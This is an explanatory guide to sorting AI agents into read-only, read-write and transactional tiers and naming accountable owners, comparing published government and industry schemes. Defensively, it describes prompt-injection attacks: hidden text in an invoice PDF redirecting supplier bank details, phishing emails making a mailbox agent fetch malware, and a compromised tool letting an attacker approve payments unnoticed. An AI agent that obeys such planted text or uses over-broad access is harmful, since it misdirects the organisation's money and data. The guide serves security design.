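# Classifying AI agents by what they may do and naming the people accountable for them

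## What agent tiers and accountable owners are

An agent tier is a class of AI agents that share the same permitted actions and required controls. An accountable owner is the named person who answers for an agent's purpose, limits and conduct. Organisations that run AI agents increasingly use both. They name an owner for each agent and sort agents by whether they may only read data, may also change it, or may commit the organisation's money or take on obligations on its behalf. Companies already do something similar with staff. A new accounts clerk can log in to only some systems, has a limit on what he or she may sign for, and has a manager who answers for the result.

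### Agents, tools, permissions and credentials

A company that receives supplier invoices by email might install an assistant to handle them. The assistant opens each message, picks out the supplier, amount and due date, looks up the matching purchase order, and decides whether to file the invoice, query a discrepancy or send the invoice on for payment. An ordinary script could do some of this by following fixed steps. The assistant is an AI agent because an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses the steps as it goes and uses tools to reach a goal. Definitions of an agent vary somewhat. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus, and instead lists common features such as planning and acting over several steps. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses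 a broader definition, which covers any compound software system that includes an AI model and takes actions in an environment.

A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or act on another system. The invoice assistant might have tools for searching the mailbox, looking up purchase orders and creating ledger entries. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into tool calls. An assistant with no route to the payment system therefore cannot pay anyone, whatever text the model produces. But the list of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do when one of them is very general. IMDA singles out "computer use" agents, which work through an ordinary screen and browser and can do whatever a person could do there.

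A permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. That definition comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. A credential is the secret key or token an agent uses to prove its identity to another system. The assistant holds its credential, while its permissions are stored in the ledger. Anyone who steals the credential gets the permissions that go with it, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that theft is easiest where organisations never change their keys, share them among several agents or guard them badly.

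A tool's credential may permit more than the tool's name suggests. For example, a tool named "look up purchase order" may run on a login that can also delete purchase orders. An agent's effective permissions are all the actions it can take through its tools, credentials and sub-agents (other agents it starts or directs), whether or not its paperwork lists them.

### The three tiers

A read-only agent may retrieve and analyse data but may not change any system, so its tier determines what it may see. A read-write agent may also create, change or delete data within set bounds, so its tier determines what it may alter. A transactional agent may commit its organisation to others by paying, ordering, contracting or making binding statements, so its tier determines what it may spend or promise in the organisation's name.

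An invoice assistant could belong in any of the three tiers, depending on what it can access, even if its model, its instructions and the office it serves stay the same. With access only to the mailbox and the purchase orders, it can only read. With the ledger tool it can also write, and with a connection to the bank it can also transact.

The three-tier form has no obvious single author, but parts of it appear in several places. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on regulated industries, includes a level for read-only agents, which can consult outside sources but cannot modify records. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has a separate type for agents that execute financial or commercial actions. Other designs use finer categories or additional criteria. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes of action, and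 Stanford University sorts its AI systems by data sensitivity and outside exposure as well as by what they can do.

All of these address the same gap. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) reports that the member organisations the Forum worked with understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should have authority to do.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the set of actions its tools and permissions let it take. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person's approval. People often conflate the two, usually with a word like "powerful", and a tier scheme that conflates them will put some agents in the wrong tier.

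IMDA uses four versions of a software engineering agent to distinguish how much an agent can access from how freely it acts. The table arranges the versions by both.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees the list of files but needs approval to open any particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with a person's approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
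| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; has no write access and no access to external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes on its own |

The agent that reads any file it likes has a good deal of freedom and still cannot break the product. The agent that asks before every edit has very little freedom, and yet one careless approval can put a bad change into the code. IMDA's list of risk factors suggests why the difference matters. It places the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect the severity of a failure, and autonomy among those that affect its probability. Roughly, then, action-space bounds how bad a mistake can be, and autonomy influences how often mistakes get through. (The split is not perfectly clean: access to external systems appears on both lists.)

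*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is lower-risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably, but the comparison still shows the problem with ranking agents on a single scale from "supervised" to "autonomous", which would treat the read-only agent as the riskier of the two. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* criticises an existing security scheme for the same reason, because its one axis combined read and write capability with degree of human oversight.

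In practice, an agent's autonomy and its action-space constrain each other. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* explains that people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so it can work reliably only if its permitted actions stay within what the model can handle unaided. An organisation that enlarges the action-space will therefore often want to reduce the autonomy. This is a reason to record both settings, and to record autonomy separately for each action. Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams, gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would be either too strict for reading or too loose for deleting.

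The three tiers classify agents by what they may do. How much approval an agent needs within its tier is a separate decision, and adding an approval step to a transactional agent does not make it read-only.

### Least privilege, reversibility and prompt injection

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles decades before AI agents, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added a second benefit, equally important to investigators, that there are fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. An invoice assistant needs access to purchase orders but not payroll records. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Developers don't set out to build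 such a bot, but broad access is quicker to grant and the bot works fine with it.

Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action. An action may be reversible in one of these respects but not another. A bookkeeper can restore an overwritten ledger entry in a minute if the system keeps old versions, and perhaps never if it does not. The company may recover a mistaken payment in full, but only after weeks of correspondence with the recipient. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them, with one that sends email to outsiders, and notes that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale. This is much of the reason to give transactions their own tier. A payment instruction may be an ordinary write to a database, but it puts the company's money in someone else's bank account.

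Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker might send the invoice assistant a PDF with a line in tiny print saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and the record must be updated before processing. A clerk would probably ring the supplier to check, but the model may just comply. The Australian guidance describes phishing emails with malicious prompts that make a mailbox-monitoring agent download malware, and adds that web searches can also bring hostile text into an agent's context.

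Tiers limit what an attacker can achieve through prompt injection, but they do not prevent it. Least privilege therefore matters more for an agent than for a conventional program, because only the agent can be made to follow instructions written in a document it processes, such as an invoice.

A scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance shows how excess access builds up and the harm it can do. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody regarded as risky, gains all of the agent's access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the activity appears in the logs as a trusted agent's normal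 work. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with lower ones tricks into acting for them. The scenario was invented for teaching and isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but the organisation's decisions in it are ordinary administrative ones.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose the invoice assistant pays a forged invoice. Several people did work that led to the payment: an engineer configured the payment tool, a security analyst approved the credential, and a clerk clicked "approve" on that morning's batch. Each is responsible for their own piece of work. Accountability is the duty to answer for the whole outcome. It belongs to the agent's owner, perhaps the head of accounts payable, who must explain why the agent could make payments, why its limit was set where it was, and what will now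 change. Legal liability is separate and concerns who must compensate the loser or face a penalty, which contracts, courts and regulators settle. Naming a manager in a register does not by itself make that manager liable, and it does not release the company from liability.

The clerk in this example is an approver, a person who accepts or rejects a particular action before it runs. Approvers are easy to mistake for owners because they are the last people to handle the transaction. In a case that IMDA reproduces, PwC Singapore separates the roles for a set of agents that draft internal reports. A use case owner remains accountable for proper use and adequate human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, an internal development group builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use the drafts check and approve them.

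Official guidance does not use these words consistently. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, recommends one "Accountable Owner" per agent, with a secondary "Responsible Owner" for agents that span business and technical work. Its glossary, however, defines an agent owner as the person "responsible" for the agent's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in policy, a phrase that combines two of the three ideas. An organisation writing its own scheme would benefit from defining these words on the first page.

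The way computer security defines accountability explains why tiers alone are not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". This worked tolerably well while principals mostly stood for people, because finding the account also identified someone to ask. An agent with its own account is a principal too, but it is not a person who can be questioned. If an invoice agent makes a payment, the log will correctly record that the agent made it, but investigators will not be able to trace the payment to a person unless someone has tied the account to one beforehand.

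### Two older practices

The division between reading and writing comes from shared computers. By 1975 a few systems, including MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System, could attach a list of authorised users to each file and distinguish permission to read it from permission to change it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a human reservation agent could make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he could supply, while a boarding agent could also print the full passenger list for his flights. If the airline wanted police requests for the list to go to management, it might withhold the list from reservation staff.

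Businesses limit who may sign for what, whether or not they use computers. A typical company lets a team leader approve small purchases, sends larger ones to a director and reserves the largest for the board. Businesses also use separation of duties, which the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains as a rule that no single person may carry out a sequence of steps that would let a fraud go undetected. For instance, the person who enters new stock in the system may not also check stock out, because they could adjust both entries to match.

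David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the two practices together in a paper they presented to computer security specialists in April 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier work had favoured the confidentiality that the defence establishment wanted over the integrity that commerce needed. They proposed a policy based on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which let users change data only through set procedures that keep the records consistent.

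The read-only and read-write tiers come fairly directly from file permissions, while the transactional tier and the accountable owner are based more on the company's signing rules. Neither file permissions nor signing rules were designed for an employee-like program that sometimes follows instructions in the messages it reads.

### Why governments took the matter up

Governments began publishing guidance specific to agents when the software moved from producing text to acting inside real systems. New South Wales issued non-mandatory guidance in October 2025. Such guidance is urgent largely because, as the New South Wales document observes, an agency can technically deploy an agent in minutes, far faster than its approval procedures were designed to run. Singapore published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than sixty companies. IMDA's stated reason is that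 agents can reach sensitive data and change their surroundings, by updating a customer database or making a payment, while continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, also published joint guidance in May 2026. They were concerned that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to software. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, that gives some grounds for this concern. In it, 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and another 39% described informal use with no policy.

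The governments disagree on how much agents should be allowed to do. Singapore's framework allows for agents that make payments, with a person approving critical steps. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks until security practices and standards mature. If organisations followed that advice literally, there would be almost no agents in the transactional tier.

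## Choosing what the tiers measure

An organisation designing a tier scheme has to decide what to assign tiers to, which property ranks one tier above another, and how many tiers to have. Published schemes differ on all three, so an agent in the top tier of one can be near the middle of another.

### The agent, the task or the single action

Most schemes classify whole agents, which suits a register with one entry and one owner for each. But the classification has to cover the agent's set-up as well as the product. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies what it calls a deployment: the model and its version, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and the accountable owner at a given time. A product in a test environment with read-only credentials carries a different risk from the same product on live systems, so a vendor's rating of its product is not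 enough to set the tier.

Agents that work together need to be classified as a group. If one agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, the group can do something that no member is permitted to do alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a group at ExxonMobil. Each agent could complete a task that a person had defined, but together they could find a gap in the data, diagnose its cause and repair it. The company rated the whole system one capability level above the individual agents.

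Classifying single actions follows the risk more precisely. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, gives a risk tier to each tool call together with its arguments, the details the agent fills in for that call. A filtered deletion and an unfiltered bulk deletion can therefore get different tiers even though they use the same tool. However, only software could classify every call this way, and the study presents its tiers as research annotations, not as a security standard.

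Classifying tools by name is quicker but less reliable. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, sorted 968 tools by keyword into 920 low-risk lookups, 27 bounded writes, and 21 dangerous tools, which act on the outside world or have effects that can't be undone. If about 95% of the tools really are low-risk, reviewers can concentrate on the other 48. But the keywords classed "run-code" as a bounded write and "python_exec" as dangerous, although both names suggest a tool that runs whatever code the agent supplies.

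A workable compromise is to classify each action and give the agent the tier of the most consequential action it can take. Managers then see one label per agent, and the enforcement software can use each action's class.

### What to rank by

Access is the simplest property to rank by, because computer systems already distinguish reading from writing. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sets out 15 permissions for an invented company and separates read from write access wherever the risks differ. Reading mostly exposes data to theft, while writing lets an intruder leave something lasting behind or impersonate someone. Grouping permissions by subject works less well, since exporting a file and reading an uploaded one are both "session" permissions in this scheme but fall in different risk tiers.

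Ranking actions by reversibility gives finer distinctions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* ranks twelve classes of action this way, and the last column below compares them with the three access tiers.

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo | Nearest access tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable | Read-only |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile in memory | Not applicable | Read-only |
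| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Fully reversible | Read-only |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, escalate a case | Fully reversible | Read-only, unless it changes a queue |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets, customer records | Reversible | Read-write |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible | Read-write |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse | Transactional if the statement is binding |
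| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible | Read-write or transactional |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible | Transactional |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a return or a suspicious-activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect | Transactional |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible, and increases risk | No good match |
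| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, grant them credentials | Increases the agent's own reach | No good match |

A11 and A12 are technically writes, but they change what an agent can do next. An agent that can edit its own permissions has no stable tier, so a three-tier scheme should prohibit these actions or treat them separately. The paper gives no reversibility rating for reading, at the top of the table, because it leaves data theft out of scope. This is a weakness, because nobody can undo the leak of a customer file.

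Zheng and colleagues rank agents by autonomy, from A1 to A5. At A1 a person calls the agent for each small task, and at A2 the agent advises but people take every action themselves. An A3 agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or some other safeguard. At A4 people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps, and at A5 the organisation sets only the policy. A separate scale, C1 to C5, rates the agent's technical capability. That rating caps the permitted autonomy level, and reviewers choose a lower level if they find the risk unacceptable.

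ExxonMobil reports keeping two systems one level below their caps. One repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data and could work unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. The company gives no results showing whether these limits prevented harm. Separating an agent's level from its cap is still useful to anyone designing tiers, because a more capable model then does not by itself give the agent wider permissions.

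Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* combines data sensitivity, actions, reversibility and autonomy into three levels: Low, Moderate and High. It also classifies every agent as individual, internal workflow or external-facing, according to where it acts and whom it reaches. Amazon Web Services' *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four "scopes", which it illustrates with a calendar assistant. In Scope 1, the assistant finds free times, and in Scope 2, it asks before sending an invitation. In Scope 3, it books without asking. In Scope 4, it finds in one meeting's notes that people agreed to hold another, and books that meeting unprompted.

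### One agent under five schemes

Suppose a clerk starts the invoice assistant each morning, and it reads invoices, updates the ledger and pays suppliers. The table shows where each scheme would probably put it, first if the clerk approves every payment and then if nobody does.

| Scheme | Ranks by | Classes | Clerk approves each payment | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Data, actions, reversibility and autonomy together | 3 levels, plus 3 deployment categories | High; internal workflow agent | High; internal workflow agent |
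| AWS | Access and autonomy together | 4 scopes | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | Reversibility, with autonomy separate | 12 action classes, 5 autonomy tiers (T0 to T4) | A1, A2, A5 and A9, at T2 | The same classes, at T3 or T4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Permitted autonomy, capped by capability | 5 levels of each | A3 | A4 |
| Three access tiers | Access | 3 tiers | Transactional | Transactional |

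Removing the clerk moves the agent up a step at AWS and ExxonMobil. It changes nothing at Stanford, where the agent is already in the top level because it can make irreversible payments. At that level it needs human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch.

Stanford's levels have a different problem, which is that some agents fit two of them. An agent qualifies for a level by meeting "any of the following" criteria, so a research assistant that only reads patient records counts as Low because it is read-only and as High because it handles health data. An organisation copying this format should add a rule that assigns each agent to the highest level it fits.

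### The objection to a single scale

The single-axis scheme that the Cloud Security Alliance criticised is the AWS matrix. Ken Huang, who co-chairs the Alliance's AI safety working group, published the critique in December 2025, objecting that the four scopes mix access with autonomy. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, the AWS post that launched the scheme, defines the two separately, as "agency" and "autonomy", and notes that an agent can have much of one and little of the other. But it then gives each scope the same level of both (none, limited, high or full), so agents with unequal levels have no obvious place.

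Huang's example of an unsupervised read-only agent is a fraud detector that examines millions of transactions a day and flags suspicious ones. It cannot block a payment or alter an account. Scope 1 is for read-only agents that a person starts and that follow a fixed path. Scope 4 is for agents that start themselves and can modify many systems. The fraud detector fits neither, so either scope would bring some controls meant for a different kind of agent.

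A payment agent that needs approval for every payment fits Scope 2, and so does a calendar assistant that asks before sending an invitation. They have the same scope number even though a careless approval wastes a meeting slot with the calendar assistant and may lose a great deal of money with the payment agent.

Huang proposes a grid with three kinds of access (read-only, write-only, read-write) and three levels of autonomy. The fraud detector goes in cell 1C, where controls include a cap of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when one session opens more than 50,000 customer records. The payment agent goes in 3A, where a person approves each complete operation.

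The grid works well for both agents, but the risk score Huang derives from it does not. He numbers the rows and columns from 1 to 3 and multiplies them, so the fraud detector (1 × 3) and the payment agent (3 × 1) both score 3 and fall in the same risk band. Worse, he calls the fraud detector "inherently lower risk" than a write-only agent that needs approval for every change, even though that agent scores only 2 (2 × 1). Multiplying the numbers is unjustified because they only rank the categories.

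Averaging can hide a serious risk in much the same way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives a typical transaction agent a total of 15 and an average of 1.25, which implies twelve dimensions. The agent scores 2 on autonomy, persistence and data sensitivity and 1 on everything else, which makes it medium risk. Raising one of those 1s to a 3 would increase the average only to about 1.42. A scheme that averages therefore needs a separate rule that raises the tier if any one score is very bad.

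There is still a good case for one simple scale. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk staff assess agents alongside engineers, and that an overly complex scheme risks inconsistent use or none. Twelve action classes allow 4,095 different combinations of permitted actions, before anyone has considered autonomy or data. A ladder also gives cautious teams an order to work in. AWS advises them to start in Scope 1 or 2 and move up as their confidence grows. (Huang would have them increase access or autonomy but never both at once, which also makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem.)

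Tiers work better if each one changes one thing from the tier before. IT-Online reports that the research firm Gartner published autonomy levels in May 2026, and that agents at the first two levels have read-only access. "Observe" agents retrieve and summarise information. "Advise" agents also draft and recommend, with people carrying out every action. A manager can see exactly what changes between the two levels.

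Huang's objection is correct, but it applies only to scales that mix properties. The simple scale of read-only, read-write and transactional measures only access. The fraud detector is read-only and the payment agent is transactional, and a separate column records their autonomy. This scale is probably the best starting point for most organisations, as long as nobody treats the tier as a complete risk rating.

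### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorts tasks instead of agents. IMDA includes its account as a case study, and the details and figures are the company's own. Dayos replaced its IT ticketing system with an AI agent in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Beforehand, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

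Tier 1 covers 60% of tickets, such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a fix, the user confirms it or objects, and no engineer takes part. Every two weeks a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning. Tier 2 covers another 30%, including updates to the chart of accounts and failed connections between systems. The agent investigates and writes up a proposed repair, but an engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which are production deployments and changes to security or permissions.

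The question about human review is a good addition, because approval is no safeguard if the reviewer cannot understand what the agent proposes. Placing access requests in Tier 1 is less convincing. Dayos treats everything in that tier as fully reversible, but withdrawing access from the wrong person does not retrieve what that person has already copied. Access requests are also hard to distinguish from permission changes, which belong in Tier 3. The person who requests a password reset also confirms it, so confirmation does not protect against an impostor. Dayos's account shows that a company can run such a scheme, but it does not show that the scheme is safe, because it gives no error rates.

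### What three access tiers ignore

If tiers measure only access, a password reset and a production deployment rank the same because both are writes. Dayos put them at opposite ends of its scale because it also considered severity and reversibility. IMDA has a longer list of factors that affect impact and likelihood.

| IMDA's factor | Affects | Do the three access tiers reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
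| Tolerance for error in the field, and how critical the work is | Impact | No |
| Access to sensitive data, especially with lasting memory | Impact | No |
| Access to external systems it could disrupt or leak data to | Impact | Partly: a transaction reaches outsiders, but so can a read-only web query |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Partly: reading versus writing, but not few actions versus many |
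| Reversibility | Impact | Partly: they set payments and contracts apart, but not deletions from edits |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | No |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | No |
| Exposure to external systems and untrusted material | Likelihood | No |
| Supply or operation by an outside party | Likelihood | No |
| Complexity of the whole system | Likelihood | No |

As a result, the read-only tier includes both an agent that reads the canteen menu and one that reads every medical record. It also includes both an agent that searches only an internal manual and one that browses the open web, where it is far more likely to meet a prompt injection.

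Extra fields in the register are a better way to record missing factors than extra tiers, because a tier for every factor would make the scheme unusable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* attaches six "modifiers" to each agent's autonomy tier, including the sensitivity of its data, the reversibility of its actions and the range of people it affects. For a three-tier scheme, the most useful fields to add are data sensitivity, autonomy and exposure to outside material. Someone must also decide in advance what each field changes. For example, a read-only agent with access to medical records might get the same review as a read-write agent.

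### Few classes or many

Two classes should be merged unless the organisation can name a control that would differ between them. Zheng and colleagues found five levels practical at ExxonMobil, but accept that others might combine the two lowest capability levels or add levels for agents that learn and improve themselves.

People who review and approve agents need few enough classes to remember, while enforcement software can handle many more. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) has seven classes: reading, adding data, modifying data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and external commitments. The first is reading, the next three are kinds of writing and the last three are kinds of transaction, so a company could show managers three tiers and have its software enforce all seven classes.

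Reviewers must also be able to agree on which class an agent belongs to. Before adopting a scheme, an organisation can ask two people to classify the same dozen agents separately. If they often disagree, the definitions need work or there are too many classes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a similar test of its own vocabulary and lists reviewer consistency as an open research question. Until someone runs that test, an organisation without specialist staff has little reason to start with twelve classes. A bank that already controls wire transfers, regulatory filings and system access separately has more reason to, since it can match the classes to those controls.

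A scheme doesn't need a class for actions that no agent may take. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes an invented company that never lets agents write to its databases, so its list of permissions doesn't include database writes. Likewise, a company that bars agents from making payments or entering contracts can replace the transactional tier with a prohibition.

Classes should also have names, because different schemes number their tiers in opposite directions. Tier 1 at Dayos gives agents the most freedom, while Tier 1 in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* is the class that the system denies by default. An engineer who moved from one scheme to the other could easily grant the wrong permissions.

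## Placing an agent in a tier

Once an organisation has defined its tiers, someone has to assign each agent to one. The tier depends on what the agent can do. Few organisations have that written down in one place, so most of the work is finding out what each agent can do.

The reviewer lists every route by which the agent can act and works out which actions each route permits. Together, these actions are the agent's effective permissions. The agent gets the tier of the most consequential action.

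### Listing the routes

Of the routes through which an agent can act, tools are the easiest to find, because a developer had to connect them. Credentials take more searching, since a configuration file may hold a key that no current tool uses. Inherited roles give an agent the permissions of its group, so an agent with an account in the "finance staff" group can open whatever finance staff can open. IMDA notes that one agent can call another as a tool, so a single entry such as "research assistant" may represent a sub-agent with as many routes as the first agent. Many tools connect to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The World Economic Forum also wants a record of every MCP connection, with its scope and the conditions for revoking it.

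What a route permits is harder to work out when the credential allows more than the tool does, as with the purchase-order search whose login can also delete orders. If the tool's code only sends searches, and the agent cannot use the login any other way, such as by opening the file that stores it, the agent can only search. Unless someone has confirmed both, the reviewer should count everything the login allows, including deletions.

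The arguments a tool accepts also matter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers have to apply least privilege at several levels, including the tools an agent can see, the arguments it can give them, the data they return and the authority it can pass to a sub-agent. A payment tool that accepts any account number permits far more than one that accepts only an existing supplier's reference number, even if both have the same name.

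### The commonest error

The most common error is probably to classify an agent by its description instead of its access. For example, a reviewer reads "helps staff match invoices" on a form and writes "read-only" without checking what the agent's login allows it to do.

There is no good count of how often whole agents differ from their descriptions, but there is one for tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them, across 2,214 servers, and found that 9.93% did not match. In the paper's opening example, a tool is described as a weather lookup, but its code also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A reviewer who read only the description would therefore miss two writes and a disclosure.

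The 9.93% doesn't measure how many tools would end up in the wrong tier, because most of the mismatches concern what a tool is for, particularly tools that do less than they promise. A reviewer who believed such a description would, if anything, place the agent in too high a tier. Although a small fraction of servers accounts for most of the problem tools, and the checker relied on a language model's judgement, one undeclared write is enough to put an agent in the wrong tier.

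### The highest-action rule

Call the agent's routes r₁ to rₙ, and let P(r) be the set of actions that route r permits. The effective permissions E are the union of these sets:

E = P(r₁) ∪ P(r₂) ∪ … ∪ P(rₙ)

The agent's tier is the highest tier of any action x in E:

tier(agent) = max { tier(x) : x ∈ E }, where read-only < read-write < transactional

An action belongs to E if any route permits it, even if the agent rarely or never uses that route. An agent that has made ten thousand lookups and no payments is still transactional if it holds a working payment key.

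Access that an agent doesn't use still counts towards its tier, because an agent picks its own tools and may pick a more powerful one than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less powerful one would have been enough. The rule may still seem harsh, because most access goes unused. The same paper cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. An owner who thinks the tier is too high should remove the unused access and ask for a new classification.

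The rule applies to each action separately, so it can miss risks that come from combining them. Reading customer records and fetching web pages are both reads, but an agent that can do both may be able to leak the records by including them in a web address. The register has to capture this risk in its fields for data sensitivity and outside exposure.

### The invoice agent

Suppose a company's invoice agent reads invoices and purchase orders, writes match notes to the accounts system, and can release payments. The reviewer finds five routes.

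| Route | What it permits | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox tool with a read-only token | Open invoices and attachments | Read-only |
| Purchase-order search | Look up orders | Read-only |
| Match-note tool | Add a note to an invoice record | Read-write |
| Payment tool with the bank's key | Pay up to £5,000 to any supplier on file | Transactional |
| "Accounts clerks" group, inherited by its login | Edit supplier records, including bank details | Read-write |

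The agent is transactional because of the fourth row. The fifth row doesn't change the tier, but it is an important finding because limiting payments to suppliers on file gives little protection if the agent can change the account numbers on that file.

The company takes the login out of the clerks' group and splits the agent in two, a reader and a payer. The reader opens the mailbox, looks up purchase orders and shows its results to a clerk on screen. It cannot change anything, so it is read-only. The payer adds match notes and pays the invoices that the clerk has checked and entered, so it is transactional. The split is worth having because neither agent can both open strangers' PDFs and make payments.

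Then someone gets tired of the retyping. The reader now puts its matches in a shared queue, and the payer automatically pays whatever appears there. Judged by its own tools, the reader has become read-write. But hidden text in a forged invoice could make it queue a false match, and the payer would send the money. The reader can therefore cause a payment without holding a payment tool, and the company has to classify the pair together:

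E(pair) = E(reader) ∪ E(payer)

The two agents together are transactional. Having a clerk click "approve" on each item in the queue would be a useful control, but it would not separate the agents, because the payee and the amount would still come from the reading agent.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) formalizes this reasoning. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach through such links. Messages count in both directions because an agent that delegates a task also reads the result. Parisel presents this as a worst-case screen, does not claim that one agent can command another, and demonstrates the method only on an invented company.

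Anyone using the method to assign tiers should change how it decides whether two agents are linked. A link counts only if its score reaches a threshold, and the score depends largely on how far apart the two agents' resources are in the organisation. In the worked example the threshold is 0.21875, while two resources inside the finance department score at most about 0.055. An agent that reads invoices and another that pays them would therefore drop out of the analysis if both worked entirely within finance. Setting the threshold to zero would keep them in, but may link every agent that uses the same database. A more practical test is whether the second agent acts on the first one's output without a person making the decision.

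The same test applies to ordinary software. If a program pays every invoice marked "matched" each night, an agent that can mark invoices that way can make payments.

Under a World Economic Forum rule, an agent called by another should use only the permissions that both hold (the intersection), whereas the highest-action rule counts every permission that either holds (the union). If software enforces the Forum's rule, a read-only agent cannot trigger a payment by calling an agent that can pay, so it can keep its lower tier. If nothing enforces it, the union is the right calculation. Enforcement also means that the paying agent would refuse every automatic payment. A company that wants those payments has to authorise the two agents as one system, which the Forum recommends for agents that work together.

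### Hard cases

An agent that operates a whole computer and browser may have only one tool, so the reviewer has to list the accounts the computer is signed in to, the passwords it has saved, and anything a visitor can do on a public website, such as placing an order or accepting a contract's terms. Being able to take such actions makes the agent transactional unless a technical restriction blocks it from those sites. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps, on a main work device that holds sensitive data, and against giving it unrestricted access to files and applications.

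An agent that runs code can use whatever files, network connections and keys are available where the code runs. If that environment is sealed, with no network and no keys, the agent may count as read-only, since its scratch files affect nobody. If the agent is given a database password, it can do whatever the password allows.

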